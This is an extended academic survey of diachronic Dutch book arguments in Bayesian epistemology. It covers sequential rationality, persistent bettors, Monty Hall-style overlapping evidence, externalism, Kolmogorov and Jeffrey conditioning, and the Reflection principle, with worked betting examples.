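Levi had a further worry, which Skyrms takes from a 1991 paper. A disclosed plan may contain a threat that the bettor would not want to carry out, in which case the agent can ignore the threat and refuse. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring sequential rationality, which means that each step of a plan must be the best choice for the player when the time comes to take it.

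Skyrms shows that the later offer can pass this test. Suppose the bettor starts with the same probabilities as the agent and updates by conditioning. After e, the bettor thinks a unit bet on A is worth $0.80 and can buy it for $0.60. The bettor expects to gain $0.20, whether or not the agent bought anything earlier. So the bettor has a good reason to make the later offer, and doesn't need to know anything the agent did not know at the start.

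The offer is credible as long as the bettor's own probability for A after e is above 0.6, or above 0.62 with the premium, even if the bettor doesn't share all the agent's opinions. If that probability is only 0.5, the bettor would be paying $0.60 for a bet worth $0.50. An agent that knew this would expect no such offer after a refusal, and Maher's escape would work. For a rule that overshoots, the inequality is reversed. If the agent posts $0.90 after e, the bettor plans to sell A at that price, which makes sense only if the bettor's own probability is below 0.9.

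Skyrms checks the later offer, but the premiums create a problem for today's trades. A bettor who shares the agent's probabilities expects to gain nothing from selling the agent three bets at fair prices, and to lose 6 cents by paying three premiums on top. If the bettor skipped these trades and waited for e, it would expect to make 9 cents instead of 3. A bettor who cares only about expected winnings would therefore not pay the agent to enter the Dutch book. Without the premiums, today's trades are rational for both sides, but neither has a positive reason to make them.

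A bettor who dislikes risk does have a reason to pay the premiums, which serve as insurance. A bettor who waits for e loses 62 cents if e is true and A is false, while the full plan guarantees a profit of at least 2 cents. A bettor who doesn't mind risk can still profit on average from the agent's rule, but has no use for a guarantee.

### Bettors who may not come back

If the bettor leaves after a refusal, the agent's payoff at the end of Maher's branch is zero again. The bettor might leave because they have only one chance to trade or have business elsewhere. The agent may also be unsure whether the bettor will leave.

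Suppose the agent thinks that the bettor will return with probability r if it refuses today's bets, and will certainly complete the plan if it buys them. Refusing then has an expected loss of r × $0.10. To persuade the agent to buy, the bettor must pay enough in premiums today to bring the agent's certain loss below that amount. The bettor's guaranteed profit is therefore less than r × d × Pr(e). If r is 1/4, the premiums must total more than 7.5 cents, and the bettor keeps less than 2.5 cents. In Maher's tree r is 0, and in Skyrms's it is 1.

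An agent has reason to set r close to 1 if the bettor shares its probabilities, because such a bettor would give up an expected 20 cents by not returning after e. Maher's tree is more plausible when something prevents the bettor from returning or when the bettor disagrees with the agent about A.

Persistence makes the same difference to money pumps, which exploit preferences instead of probabilities. Suppose an agent has x and prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. A trader offers to swap x for y, then y for z, then z for x, each for a small fee. After three swaps, the agent has x again and has paid three fees.

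Rabinowicz describes how a sophisticated agent deals with this. Such an agent predicts what it will choose at each later stage, starting with the last, and uses those predictions to choose its best present step. It knows that if it held z, it would pay to get x back. So once it holds y, it will refuse the second swap, because it prefers y with one fee paid to x with three fees paid. It therefore makes only the first swap and ends up with something it likes better than what it had.

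This works because the trader leaves after a refusal. Now suppose there are three stages, and the trader repeats any offer that the agent has refused. The agent will trade at the last stage, because no more offers follow. If it refuses once before then, it will end up with z and two fees paid. If it never refuses, it will end up with x and three fees paid, which it prefers to z. It therefore makes all three swaps. Rabinowicz proved that this result holds for cycles and pumps of any length, provided that the fees are too small to reverse the agent's preferences. In both kinds of case, foresight helps only if a refusal also stops the later offers.

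### Agents that can bind their later choices

The agent in Skyrms's tree can predict its later choice but cannot control it. An agent able to settle both choices today could pick any of the four rows of the table, and the last two are better than the first two. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), Rabinowicz argues that all such schemes depend on a "disunified" agent, one that decides about each offer separately.

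Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended a milder form of control, resolute choice. As Rabinowicz explains it, a resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it, though it remains able to depart from it. The plan might change the agent's later preferences, or the agent's commitment might outweigh them. McClennen favours the second explanation. He thinks a person's later self has reason to comply if the plan is a fair compromise from which the earlier and later selves all gain. He does not think the earlier decision is binding merely because it was made first.

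The plan to refuse every trade meets this condition in the running example. With 2-cent premiums, a sophisticated agent loses 2 cents if e is true and 4 cents if e is false. A resolute agent that refuses everything loses nothing, so it does better after either observation. Still, it must keep to the plan when e is true and the bettor offers it $0.62 for a bet it now values at $0.60.

Judged by today's probabilities, the agent could do even better if it bought the three bets, collected 6 cents in premiums, and resolved not to sell A for less than $0.80 after e. Its expected gain would then be 6 cents, and the bettor would have no guaranteed profit.

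Both plans protect the agent by stopping it from trading at the price its rule gives after e. An agent that will sell A only for $0.80 or more is using yesterday's conditional probability as its minimum selling price. It may still believe that A has a probability of 0.6, but it no longer uses that belief to decide what to sell. Resolute choice therefore makes the faulty rule harmless only to the extent that the agent stops acting on the rule.

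### Whether the losing agent has chosen badly

Levi returned to the dispute in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002). He accepts that an agent facing Skyrms's persistent bettor does best to buy today's bets, but denies that the resulting loss shows any irrationality.

His argument depends on which options the agent has. One option dominates another if it gives a better result in every outcome. In the election example, declining both bets dominated buying them. In Skyrms's tree, the agent's two present options are the first two rows of the table. Neither dominates the other, because refusing is worse if A and e are both true and better otherwise. Only the last row dominates the first, and the agent cannot choose it today. Levi compares the loss to a tax on the agent's way of changing its mind. Someone who must pay a tax is worse off but has not necessarily made a mistake. Maher had given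 a similar reply in 1993. According to Hájek, Maher distinguished accepting a sure loss from choosing a dominated act and considered only the second irrational.

Rabinowicz answers that the election example is closer to the case of the persistent bettor than it looks. The agent there also loses only because it considers each bet on its own. If it considered the two together, it would see that they cost $1.10 and pay $1, and would decline. To make the cases match, he supposes that the agent facing a persistent bettor could decide today about all the offers but never thinks to do so. The option in the last row is then available and dominates what the agent actually does, as in the election example.

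Rabinowicz takes both kinds of Dutch book to support the conditional advice that an agent that wants to decide about offers one at a time had better satisfy the constraints. He does not conclude that breaking the rule is irrational in itself. He thinks the advice is stronger for bets at different times, because it is harder to coordinate decisions over months than to consider two bets offered together. By 2014, he reports, Levi had moved further from such arguments and seemed to reject them all, including those about bets made together.

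Rabinowicz's change to the example gives the agent an ability that Skyrms's agent lacks. For an agent that can't control its later choices, Levi is right that nothing it could do today would be certain to turn out better than the Dutch book. Maher's driver is an example. The driver correctly distrusts a future opinion, can't prevent it, and will lose money if a bettor is ready to exploit that opinion. Levi and Maher dispute only what the loss shows about the agent's rationality, not the theorem's claim about exploitation. This leaves open whether an agent that could choose its update rule in advance would have reason to choose a different one.

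### Choosing the rule before the bets begin

Skyrms models that earlier choice as a game. The agent and the bettor start with the same probabilities, and the bettor updates by conditioning. The agent first chooses an update rule. The bettor then trades, both sides learn whether e is true, the agent posts new prices, and the bettor trades again.

If the agent chooses conditioning, the two sides agree on the value of every bet at every stage. They have no reason to trade, and any trade they do make has an expected gain of zero for both, so the game is worth zero to the agent.

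If the agent chooses the faulty rule, the bettor can wait and buy A for $0.60 if e is true. Under the probabilities they share at the start, the bettor's expected gain is 10 cents per unit bet, and the agent's expected loss is the same. The agent does better to choose conditioning.

In Skyrms's sense, an equilibrium is a combination of strategies that neither player would see any advantage in abandoning at any point. The combination in which the agent conditions and the bettor stays out of the market is an equilibrium. If the agent chooses any other rule, the combination is not an equilibrium, because the agent could always improve its expected result by switching to conditioning.

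The same calculation works for the other rules considered earlier. An agent that ignores the evidence will sell A for $0.55 when the bettor thinks it worth $0.80, or buy it for $0.55 when the bettor thinks it worth $0.30. The bettor expects to gain 25 cents either way, which is also the most that a Dutch book could guarantee with one unit bet on A after the observation. So in this game the bettor can earn the same amount on average without a Dutch book. Skyrms's equilibrium argument rests on expected gains, judged by the agent's probabilities when it picks the rule.

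Maher largely agrees with him on this. He proves that, under certain conditions, a person never expects to do better by adopting a change of belief that violates Reflection than by adopting one that satisfies it, and derives the same result for conditioning. The main conditions are that the change affects the person only through later choices, and that the person would learn at least as much from the alternative. Skyrms notes that he, Maher and Levi had come to agree on most of the substance.

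#### Odds chosen for profit

The equilibrium result depends on the bettor and the agent sharing the same probabilities. Suppose the bettor gives A a probability of only 0.5 after e, while the agent thinks today that a bet on A would then be worth $0.80. If the agent's rule is conditioning, the bettor will sell it the bet for $0.80, and the agent expects to break even. If the rule sets the price at $0.60, the bettor will still sell, and the agent pays $0.60 for a bet it values today at $0.80. By today's probabilities, the agent expects to make 10 cents more per unit bet with the faulty rule than with conditioning.

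An agent facing such a bettor has a reason to post prices that do not follow its conditional probabilities. The bettor could still follow the other plan, buying A back at $0.60 to complete a Dutch book, but thinks A is worth only $0.50 after e and expects to make more by selling.

Border and Segal (1994) point out in *Dutch Books and Conditional Probability* that an oddsmaker chooses odds strategically, in a game against bettors. They find that equilibrium odds need not follow the rule of conditional probability, and they question whether Dutch book arguments belong in the foundations of decision theory. Their result is compatible with Skyrms's, because his bettor has the agent's own prior, but it weakens the inference from an agent's prices to its beliefs. A bookmaker that posts $0.60 after e may believe that A has a probability of 0.8 and have chosen the lower price because of how it expects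 its customers to bet.

### What the stronger result leaves open

Skyrms concludes that disclosure and sequential rationality make no difference in Lewis's learning situation, where conditioning is still the only safe rule. Neither this stronger result nor the original theorem requires anyone to follow an update rule.

An agent without an updating rule cannot work through Skyrms's tree, because it doesn't know today what price it will accept after e. The bettor can't plan the bets either, because the size of the side bet depends on d, which nobody can calculate in advance. Hájek observes that a bettor could still choose the right bets by luck. The agent would then lose in every outcome, but the bettor would have had no plan to disclose.

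Skyrms also agrees with Maher that an agent must weigh the disadvantages of coherence against its benefits, and one of Maher's examples shows how the disadvantages can be greater. You may bet on either side of an upcoming coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. You have no idea how the coin will land, so at present you would not bet. You think there is a 90% chance that an acquaintance, Persi, knows the result. But you also know that if you ask him, you will become certain of whatever he tells you, although by your present probabilities you should be only 90% sure.

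Asking Persi therefore means breaking the rule of conditioning. Maher calculates that asking is still worth 0.9 × $1 – 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, while not asking is worth nothing. If a bettor would then sell you a unit bet on Persi's answer for $1, you would expect to lose 10 cents on it, because you value the bet today at only $0.90. Asking would still be worthwhile unless the bettor could sell you seven or more of these bets.

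## What the theorem assumes about the evidence

The barometer example meets all of Lewis's conditions. The possible observations form a partition, each has a positive probability, and the agent announces its rule before learning with certainty which one occurred. Real evidence often fails at least one of these conditions. An agent that conditions may then be certain to lose money, while an agent that updates in some other way is safe.

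### Observations that overlap

In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host has put a car behind one of three doors, and the agent thinks each door equally likely. The agent picks door 1. The host then opens one of the other two doors, always choosing an empty one.

Suppose he opens door 3. The agent learns that door 3 is empty, which it previously gave a probability of 2/3. If it conditions on this, its price for a unit bet on door 1 rises from 1/3 to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and its price for door 2 also rises to 1/2. If he opens door 2 instead, doors 1 and 3 both end up at 1/2. A bettor can exploit this with two trades:

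- Before the host opens a door, the bettor buys a unit bet on door 1 for a third of a dollar.
- Afterwards, the bettor buys a unit bet on the other closed door for half a dollar.

The bettor pays 5/6 of a dollar and always collects $1, because the car is behind one of those two doors. The agent loses 1/6 of a dollar, or about 17 cents.

This doesn't contradict Lewis's theorem, because the agent's possible observations don't form a partition. "Door 2 is empty" and "door 3 is empty" are both true if the car is behind door 1. Conditioning on either one raises the agent's price for a bet on door 1, and the agent is certain to learn one of them.

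The agent can avoid the loss by conditioning on the fact that the host opened door 3, and not merely on the fact that door 3 is empty. The host will open exactly one door, so his possible actions do form a partition. If the agent thinks he chooses at random when the car is behind door 1, its probabilities are as follows:

| | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind door 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
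| Car behind door 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Car behind door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

After the host opens door 3, the price of door 1 is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3 and the price of door 2 is 2/3. The bettor's two bets now cost a dollar in total.

Suppose the agent instead thinks that, when the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 with probability q. Its price for door 1 will then be q/(1 + q) if he opens door 3 and (1 – q)/(2 – q) if he opens door 2. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, proves a general result about two overlapping observations, which implies that, whatever the value of q, these prices do not expose the agent to a sure loss. An agent with the wrong q may still lose on average.

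If q is 1, the price of door 1 after the host opens door 3 is 1/2, the same price that made the first agent exploitable. It is safe here because this agent would price door 1 at zero if the host opened door 2. So whether a response to one observation is safe depends on how the agent would have responded to the other.

Gallow argues that the bettor can win without knowing more than the agent, because the bettor needs only a disposition to offer the right bet after each observation, just as the agent has a disposition to adopt the right probabilities. If the agent posts its prices, the bettor needs even less, and can sell the bet on door 1 back at the agent's new price, which is sure to be higher.

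The agent can't solve the problem by changing today's prices, although the agent with the faulty barometer rule could. Suppose it raises its price for door 1 to 1/2 today, because it expects to end up there, and lowers the other doors to 1/4 each. Conditioning will then raise the price for door 1 to 2/3. If the agent starts at 2/3 instead, conditioning will raise the price to 4/5, and so on. Gallow uses this regress to illustrate a conflict between conditioning and Reflection that Matthias Hild noticed in 1998. The two agree only if the agent is already certain that the car is behind door 1 or certain that it isn't.

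#### Gallow's argument against the argument for conditioning

Gallow thinks such cases undermine the Dutch book argument for conditioning even where the observations do form a partition. In his example, an object in a room is a blue sphere, a green sphere or a green cube. The agent will either see its colour or feel its shape, but not both. A truthful friend who has already been inside tells the agent one of three things about what it will learn:

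- that the object is green or that it is blue;
- that the object is green or that it is spherical;
- that the object is cubical or that it is spherical.

None of these statements rules out any of the three objects, and Gallow first supposes that they leave the agent's probabilities unchanged. An agent that hears the first statement faces a partition, so it must condition on "green" if it learns that. An agent that hears the third must likewise condition on "spherical". But "green" and "spherical" overlap, so an agent that hears the second statement faces the Monty Hall problem, with the green sphere in place of door 1. If it gives each object a probability of 1/3 and conditions, its price for a bet on the green sphere will rise to 1/2 whichever of the two it learns.

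Suppose that the right response to evidence depends only on the agent's earlier probabilities and on what it learned. The agent that hears the second statement must then respond to "green" and "spherical" as the other two do, and a bettor can exploit it. So this supposition is incompatible with the claim that a rational agent is never exploitable, which the Dutch book argument for conditioning relies on. Yet conditioning, as philosophers usually state it, relies on the supposition. Gallow concludes that the argument is invalid, not just limited in scope.

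Hild, Aaron Bronfman and Miriam Schoenfield respond by restricting conditioning to cases where the possible pieces of evidence form a partition. Christensen instead denies that exploitable agents must be irrational. The restriction is enough for the narrower question of which agents can be exploited. The theorems remain true, but an agent that relies on them for protection must consider what else it might have learned, including when an opponent chooses its evidence.

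### Agents that cannot tell what they have learned

Another response is to deny that evidence ever overlaps. In the Monty Hall problem, the agent can see which door the host opened, and a full description of its evidence would include that. Gallow doubts that anyone's evidence is as rich as Lewis assumed. Someone who looks at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible without learning that there are 1,157 stars in view. A complete description of what a person saw leaves open whether they heard something, unless it adds that there was no other evidence.

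The observations would still form a partition if an agent that learned e always also learned that e was all it had learned. Timothy Williamson argues that this condition can fail, using the example of a quick look at a distant, unmarked clock. The look reveals only that the hand is within a certain interval. Suppose the viewer also knows that a look never yields an interval that ends exactly at the hand's position. A viewer who knew which interval the look had yielded could then rule out its endpoints. That would make the evidence stronger than we assumed, so the viewer can't know exactly what the evidence is.

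Zendejas Medina's *Just as Planned* (2023) uses "externalism" for the view that a rational agent can be uncertain about its own evidence, and illustrates it with a sceptical scenario. An agent is about to open its eyes. If it sees a real hand, it learns that there is a hand. If a demon creates the illusion of a hand, the agent learns only that it seems to see one. Otherwise, it learns that it doesn't seem to see a hand.

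Suppose the agent gives these cases probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If there is an illusion, it will condition on seeming to see a hand, and its price for "there is a hand" will be 0.4/0.5 = $0.80. In the other two cases the price will be $1 or zero. A bettor can make a sure profit as follows:

1. Today, the bettor sells the agent a bet that pays $0.80 if there is an illusion. The fair price is $0.08.
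2. If the agent later prices "there is a hand" at $0.80, the bettor sells it a unit bet on that.

The agent posts $0.80 only when there is no hand, so it always loses the second bet. That loss cancels its winnings on the first bet, and the agent loses 8 cents overall in all three cases. It could avoid this loss if it recognised the illusion from its own price, but it would then know what its evidence was.

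*Externalism and exploitability* (Das 2022) argues that the Dutch book argument conflicts with the view that evidence can entail facts about the external world, as it does when the agent sees a real hand. An abstract for an earlier talk to the Jowett Society (2018), a philosophy society at Oxford, gives two conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for an update rule to be immune to exploitation. The rule must be transparent, which means roughly that the agent is certain what evidence it has. The agent in the hand example breaks this condition. The rule must also be reflective, which means that the agent cannot undertake an inquiry that it knows will raise its probability for some proposition. The agent that conditions on an empty door breaks this one. Anyone who accepts that evidence can entail facts about the external world must allow that conditioning can violate either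 condition.

Hild and Schoenfield would apply the Monty Hall remedy here and have the agent condition on the fact that it learned e. This removes the sure loss, but an agent fooled by the demon would have to become certain that there was an illusion. Zendejas Medina objects that the agent has no such information. A poker player may rightly plan to raise if they have the best hand, but they need not raise if they don't know they have it. Likewise, a plan for what to believe after learning e binds the agent only if it has learned that it learned e. This reply may show that the agent is not irrational, but a bettor who trades at the agent's posted prices would still take the 8 cents.

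### Observations with probability zero

The sure loss in Lewis's construction is d × Pr(e), which is zero if the agent gives e probability zero. Pr(A|e) is then also undefined. In 1994, Vann McGee proved versions of both theorems for a finite list of observations, some of which could have probability zero. A finite list can't cover a continuous quantity, which has infinitely many possible values, so Rescorla used the theory of conditional probability that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933.

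Suppose a machine picks a number x at random between 0 and 1, and then makes a coin that lands heads with probability x. The agent will learn x before the toss. Each value of x has probability zero, but the sensible rule is clearly to price heads at x.

Kolmogorov's theory tests a rule over ranges of values. Let A be "heads", and let G be any set of values such that the agent will learn whether x belongs to it. The new prices P(A|x) must satisfy

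Pr(A and G) = ∫ P(A|x) dPr(x), taken over the values in G.

If G contains the values above 1/2, the later prices average $0.75 and G has probability 0.5, so today's price for "heads and x is above 1/2" must be $0.375. If G contains every value, the formula becomes the martingale condition.

Suppose the agent instead announces that it will price heads at x − 0.1 whenever x is above 1/2. Today, the bettor arranges to sell the agent a unit bet on heads for x dollars if x turns out to be above 1/2. The agent considers this fair, because the expected payoff and the expected price are both $0.375. If x is above 1/2, the bettor then buys the bet back for 10 cents less. The bettor also sells the agent a side bet that costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if x is above 1/2. The agent therefore loses 5 cents whatever x turns out to be, which is again d × Pr(G).

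Rescorla proves that this works in general against a rule that fails Kolmogorov's test, and that no bettor has such a plan against a rule that passes. An agent whose rule passes could still price heads at zero when x is exactly 0.7, because one value makes no difference to the integral. A bettor could profit at that value and break even at all the others, but the agent is certain today that x won't be 0.7. Rescorla thinks it is rational to ignore such a loss. In his view, Kolmogorov's theory determines conditional probabilities as precisely as Dutch books can.

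The right probability can also depend on what the agent might have learned instead. Suppose a point lands at random on a globe, and the agent learns that it is on a particular great circle. Consider two opposite arcs of this circle, each 60 degrees long. If the agent's instrument measured latitude and the circle is the equator, the arcs together have a probability of 1/3, their share of the circle's length. If the instrument measured longitude, the circle consists of two opposite meridians. If the arcs are centred on the equator, their probability is then 1/2, because neighbouring meridians are furthest apart there and the thin strip between them has more of its area near the equator. Kolmogorov's theory gives no probability conditional on the circle alone. Many philosophers dislike this relativity, but the Monty Hall problem shows the same dependence on what the agent might have learned.

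If the family of propositions that the agent will learn about is unusual enough, a rule can pass Kolmogorov's test and still give probability zero to what the agent has just learned. Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked*, find that agents who follow Kolmogorov's rule are exploitable if and only if they are uncertain of their evidence in this way. Rescorla's safety theorem is consistent with this result because it covers only betting plans that satisfy a technical condition called measurability.

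### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Richard Jeffrey thought that experience rarely makes anyone certain of a proposition. Suppose the agent glimpses the barometer in poor light, and its probability for e rises from 0.5 to 0.7. It can't condition on e, because it isn't sure of e, and it may have no proposition that describes the glimpse. Jeffrey's rule keeps the old conditional probabilities and changes only the weights:

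new Pr(A) = Pr(A|e) × new Pr(e) + Pr(A|not-e) × new Pr(not-e).

In the running example, this gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If the new probability of e is 1, the rule reduces to conditioning. The rule takes the 0.7 as given and does not determine how much a glimpse should change the agent's probability of e.

Skyrms's 1987 coherence result for Jeffrey's rule, as Gallow presents it, adds a second stage in which the agent finds out for certain whether e is true. Lewis's theorem applies to that stage, so the agent's price for A on learning e must equal its conditional price after the glimpse. Suppose that any glimpse would lower this conditional price from $0.80 to $0.75. The bettor sells the agent the conditional bet for $0.80 today and, if e proves true, buys a unit bet on A from the agent for $0.75. The bettor also sells the agent, for 2.5 cents, a side bet that pays 5 cents if e is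 true, so the agent loses 2.5 cents whatever happens. To be safe, the agent must keep its conditional prices at $0.80 and $0.30 throughout, as Jeffrey's rule requires. Skyrms also proved that an agent that follows the rule is safe in this two-stage situation.

Gallow points out that the proof doesn't show what an agent should do if the second stage never comes. In 1980, Armendt had given an argument without a second stage, but it requires the agent to have probabilities for propositions that describe its own shifts in belief.

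All the possible shifts must also concern the same partition. Suppose that, instead of opening a door, the Monty Hall host mumbles the number of an empty one. The agent will become either 90% sure that door 2 is empty or 90% sure that door 3 is. By Jeffrey's rule, its price for a $1 bet on door 1 will be 0.9 × 1/2 = $0.45 in both cases, up from a third of a dollar. A bettor who buys the bet from the agent before the host speaks and sells it back afterward makes nearly 12 cents.

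Even on a single partition, an agent that follows the rule can be exploited if its shifts all go the same way. If every possible glimpse of the barometer would raise the agent's price for e, a bettor could buy bets on e today and sell them back later at a profit. Skyrms's theorem excludes this case by assuming that any shift on the partition can occur.

An agent can also become certain of something false, for example by misreading the barometer. Rescorla (2025) observes in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* that earlier work on Kolmogorov's rule assumed agents learn only truths, although misplaced certainty is common in science and philosophy. He extends the two theorems to agents that may be wrong about what they have learned.

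### Agents without a rule

Lewis's bettor has to know the agent's rule in advance, a point van Fraassen emphasized in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He held that rationality doesn't require anyone to commit to a rule. If an agent waits for the evidence before deciding how to revise its beliefs, the bettor has no rule to exploit. Gallow similarly notes that an agent picking its new probabilities at random is not open to a Dutch book. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, go further and deny that conditioning is the only rational way to change one's beliefs.

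Rescorla replies that an agent that departs from conditioning has a policy that looks pointlessly risky by the agent's own present probabilities. His reply resembles Skyrms's view that a Dutch book is only a symptom. It is a good answer to the case of an agent that keeps its policy secret, but it is weaker for van Fraassen's agent, which has no policy to assess.

Still, an agent needs to be very unpredictable to be safe. Suppose the agent in the running example hasn't decided what price to post for A after e, except that it will be between $0.50 and $0.70. The bettor can sell it the conditional bet for $0.80 today and, if e is true, buy A back for at least 10 cents less. A side bet that costs the agent 5 cents and pays 10 cents if e is true completes the Dutch book. The agent loses 5 cents if e is false and at least 5 cents if e is true. The bettor only needs to know whether the price will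 be above or below $0.80, and by at least how much.

If the agent will toss a coin after learning e to decide whether to price a bet on A at $0.70 or $0.90, the bettor doesn't know today which way to trade. The bettor therefore has no sure profit, as long as the agent takes no bets on the coin. But the bettor can wait for the price, then buy the bet at $0.70 or sell it at $0.90. By the agent's present probabilities, the bet will be worth $0.80 if e is true, so either trade has an expected gain of 10 cents. Since e has a probability of 0.5, the agent can expect today to lose 5 cents per unit bet to anyone who remembers its old prices.

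## What the bettor must know about the agent's beliefs

Lewis's bettor must know the agent's update rule and make the same observation as the agent. In 1984, van Fraassen described a Dutch book that requires neither. Its bets are about the agent's own later probability, so the bettor must learn that probability once the agent has it. The book works against any agent that violates Reflection, the principle that an agent's probability for H, given that its later probability for H will be r, should be r.

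### An agent that distrusts its later self

Suppose the agent gives H a probability of 0.5 today. It thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will give it a drug tonight that raises its probability for H to 0.9, whether or not H is true. Otherwise, its probability will stay at 0.5. Let Q be the proposition that its probability for H tonight will be 0.9. Being drugged is no evidence for H, so the agent's current probability for H given Q is 0.5, but Reflection requires it to be 0.9.

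Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, sets out the bettor's trades. With these numbers, they are:

- Today, buy from the agent, for $0.50, a conditional bet that pays $1 if H and Q are both true and returns the price if Q is false.
- Today, sell the agent, for $0.16, a bet that pays $0.40 if Q is true.
- Tonight, if Q is true, sell the agent a unit bet on H for $0.90.

The table shows the agent's net result on each trade.

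| | H and Q true | Q true, H false | Q false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on H | –$0.50 | +$0.50 | $0 |
| Bet on Q | +$0.24 | +$0.24 | –$0.16 |
| Tonight's bet on H | +$0.10 | –$0.90 | no trade |
| Total | –$0.16 | –$0.16 | –$0.16 |

These are Lewis's trades with Q in place of e, reversed because the agent's later price is too high. The average of tonight's possible prices for H is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. The loss is also the difference between this average and today's price, so the agent breaks the martingale condition. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (Fuchs and Schack, 2018) credits that condition to Michael Goldstein and Glenn Shafer, who both published it in 1983.

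Van Fraassen concluded that a rational agent must obey Reflection as well as conditioning. But the agent in the example seems reasonable. To obey Reflection without changing what it expects of the drug, it would have to treat being drugged as strong evidence for H. People who expect to forget things have the same problem. Someone eating meatballs tonight is certain that they are eating meatballs, but may expect to give this a probability of only 0.1 in a year. Reflection would then require them to give it a probability of 0.1 now.

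This is awkward for Lewis's argument. If a sure loss shows that an agent that doesn't condition is irrational, a sure loss from the same trades should show that the drugged agent is irrational too.

### Accepting the result, or rejecting both arguments

Fuchs and Schack accept that such agents are incoherent, and treat Reflection as a way to detect the incoherence. Their example is a driver like Maher's, who today puts the risk of an accident when driving drunk at 1%, but will put it at one in a million once drunk. Reflection doesn't determine which opinion the driver should change. The driver could restore coherence by deciding not to drink, or could give the car keys to a friend. Giving up the keys leaves both opinions unchanged but stops the driver from acting on the later one. This is good advice for avoiding losses, but it gives the driver no reason to doubt today's estimate of 1%.

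They also argue that coherence constrains only what an agent expects today about its later probabilities. Suppose a physicist records 4,000 photon measurements as zeros and ones and finds about 2,000 of each. The physicist's initial probabilities treated the order of the results as irrelevant, so conditioning gives a probability of about 0.5 for the next digit being one. The physicist then notices that the results match the first 4,000 binary digits of π and becomes 99% sure that the next digit will match too. This departs from conditioning, but no bettor could have planned a Dutch book around it, because even the physicist did not expect it.

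Christensen, who denies that a sure loss shows irrationality, applies the same three bets to a married couple in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991). Q is now the proposition that the wife's probability for H is 0.9, and the husband's probability for H given Q is 0.5. The bettor makes the first two trades with the husband and the third with the wife, and the couple's joint account loses 16 cents in every outcome. The couple could prevent this only if the husband's probability for H, given that his wife's is r, were also r. Christensen calls this principle "solidarity" and finds it clearly absurd.

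Fuchs and Schack reply that solidarity is a reasonable ideal for a couple with a joint account, who would benefit from discussing their disagreements. But the account would be just as safe from the bettor if the discussion led the better-informed spouse to adopt the other's mistake. Christensen is therefore right that protection from the bettor is a poor guide to whose beliefs are better. If his comparison defeats van Fraassen's argument for Reflection, though, it also defeats Lewis's argument for conditioning.

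Christensen (1996) reports a more general complaint about Dutch book arguments, that no bookie both knows a person's degrees of belief and can force that person to bet. Lewis's theorem assumes that the bookie has this knowledge and that the person is willing to bet.

### Attempts to separate the two arguments

In 2009, Rachael Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to show that Lewis's Dutch book reveals incoherence and van Fraassen's reveals only self-doubt. An ordinary Dutch book makes the agent lose money in every situation where its beliefs would lead it to accept the bets. Briggs counts a book as revealing incoherence only if the bets lose money in every possible situation, including those where the agent's beliefs are different. The idea comes from G. E. Moore's observation that it is odd to believe "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", although one can suppose it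 without contradiction. Similarly, an agent can suppose that its later opinion will be wrong.

Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* gives an example of how the test works. Delia is 70% sure that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by 10 p.m. she will be drunk and 90% sure that they are healthy, but she would not treat that as evidence. Van Fraassen's book of three bets costs her 4 pence. If her probability at 10 p.m. were not 0.9 but all three bets still counted, and kebabs were healthy, she would lose 4 pence on the side bet, break even on the conditional bet and win 10 pence on the last one. Because she would be 6 pence ahead, the bets do not reveal incoherence.

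Taken literally, the test gives a different result for the drugged agent. If Q is false and H is true, that agent loses 16 cents on the side bet and wins 10 cents on the bet on H, for a net loss of 6 cents. It loses more in every other situation. The test would therefore classify the agent as incoherent, even though it has the same kind of reason as Delia for distrusting its later opinion.

Mahtani points out another difficulty. Fred, a science student, will overreact if an experiment favours his hypothesis, so he will not condition. His numbers are the same as Delia's. If the experiment in fact goes against the hypothesis but the hypothesis is true, the three bets together would gain him 6 pence. The test would then excuse Fred too, unless it considers only situations in which whatever the agent learns is true. Briggs restricts the test in this way.

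Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that the test then misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Suppose the drugged agent will have a perfect brain scanner that shows tonight whether its probability for H is 0.9. Q is now something the agent may learn, so the test covers only situations in which the scanner is right, and the agent loses money on van Fraassen's book in all of them. The test therefore classifies the agent as incoherent. But a scanner gives the agent no reason to trust an opinion produced by a drug. Mahtani concludes that without a satisfactory test, philosophers should reject all Dutch book arguments about changes of belief, including Lewis's.

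#### Hiding the meanings from the bettor

In a later, more hopeful article, Mahtani proposes that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses money under every interpretation of the sentences involved. Logical words such as "not" and "all" keep their meanings, but other words can mean anything. For example, someone who prices "all whales are mammals" at 60 pence and "not all whales are mammals" at 50 pence will lose 10 pence even if "whales" means fish.

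Mahtani imagines a bettor who has a list of the agent's sentences and prices but no dictionary to look up what the sentences mean. The bettor can refresh the list at any time but can't see future prices, because a bettor who could see them could exploit any agent that learns.

Van Fraassen's book fails this test because the bettor doesn't know what the sentence "tonight's probability for H will be 0.9" means. In the drug example, suppose the agent's probability stays at 0.5, so the bettor makes no offer tonight. If the sentence has a meaning that makes it true anyway, today's two bets pay out as though Q were true, and the agent gains 74 cents if H is false.

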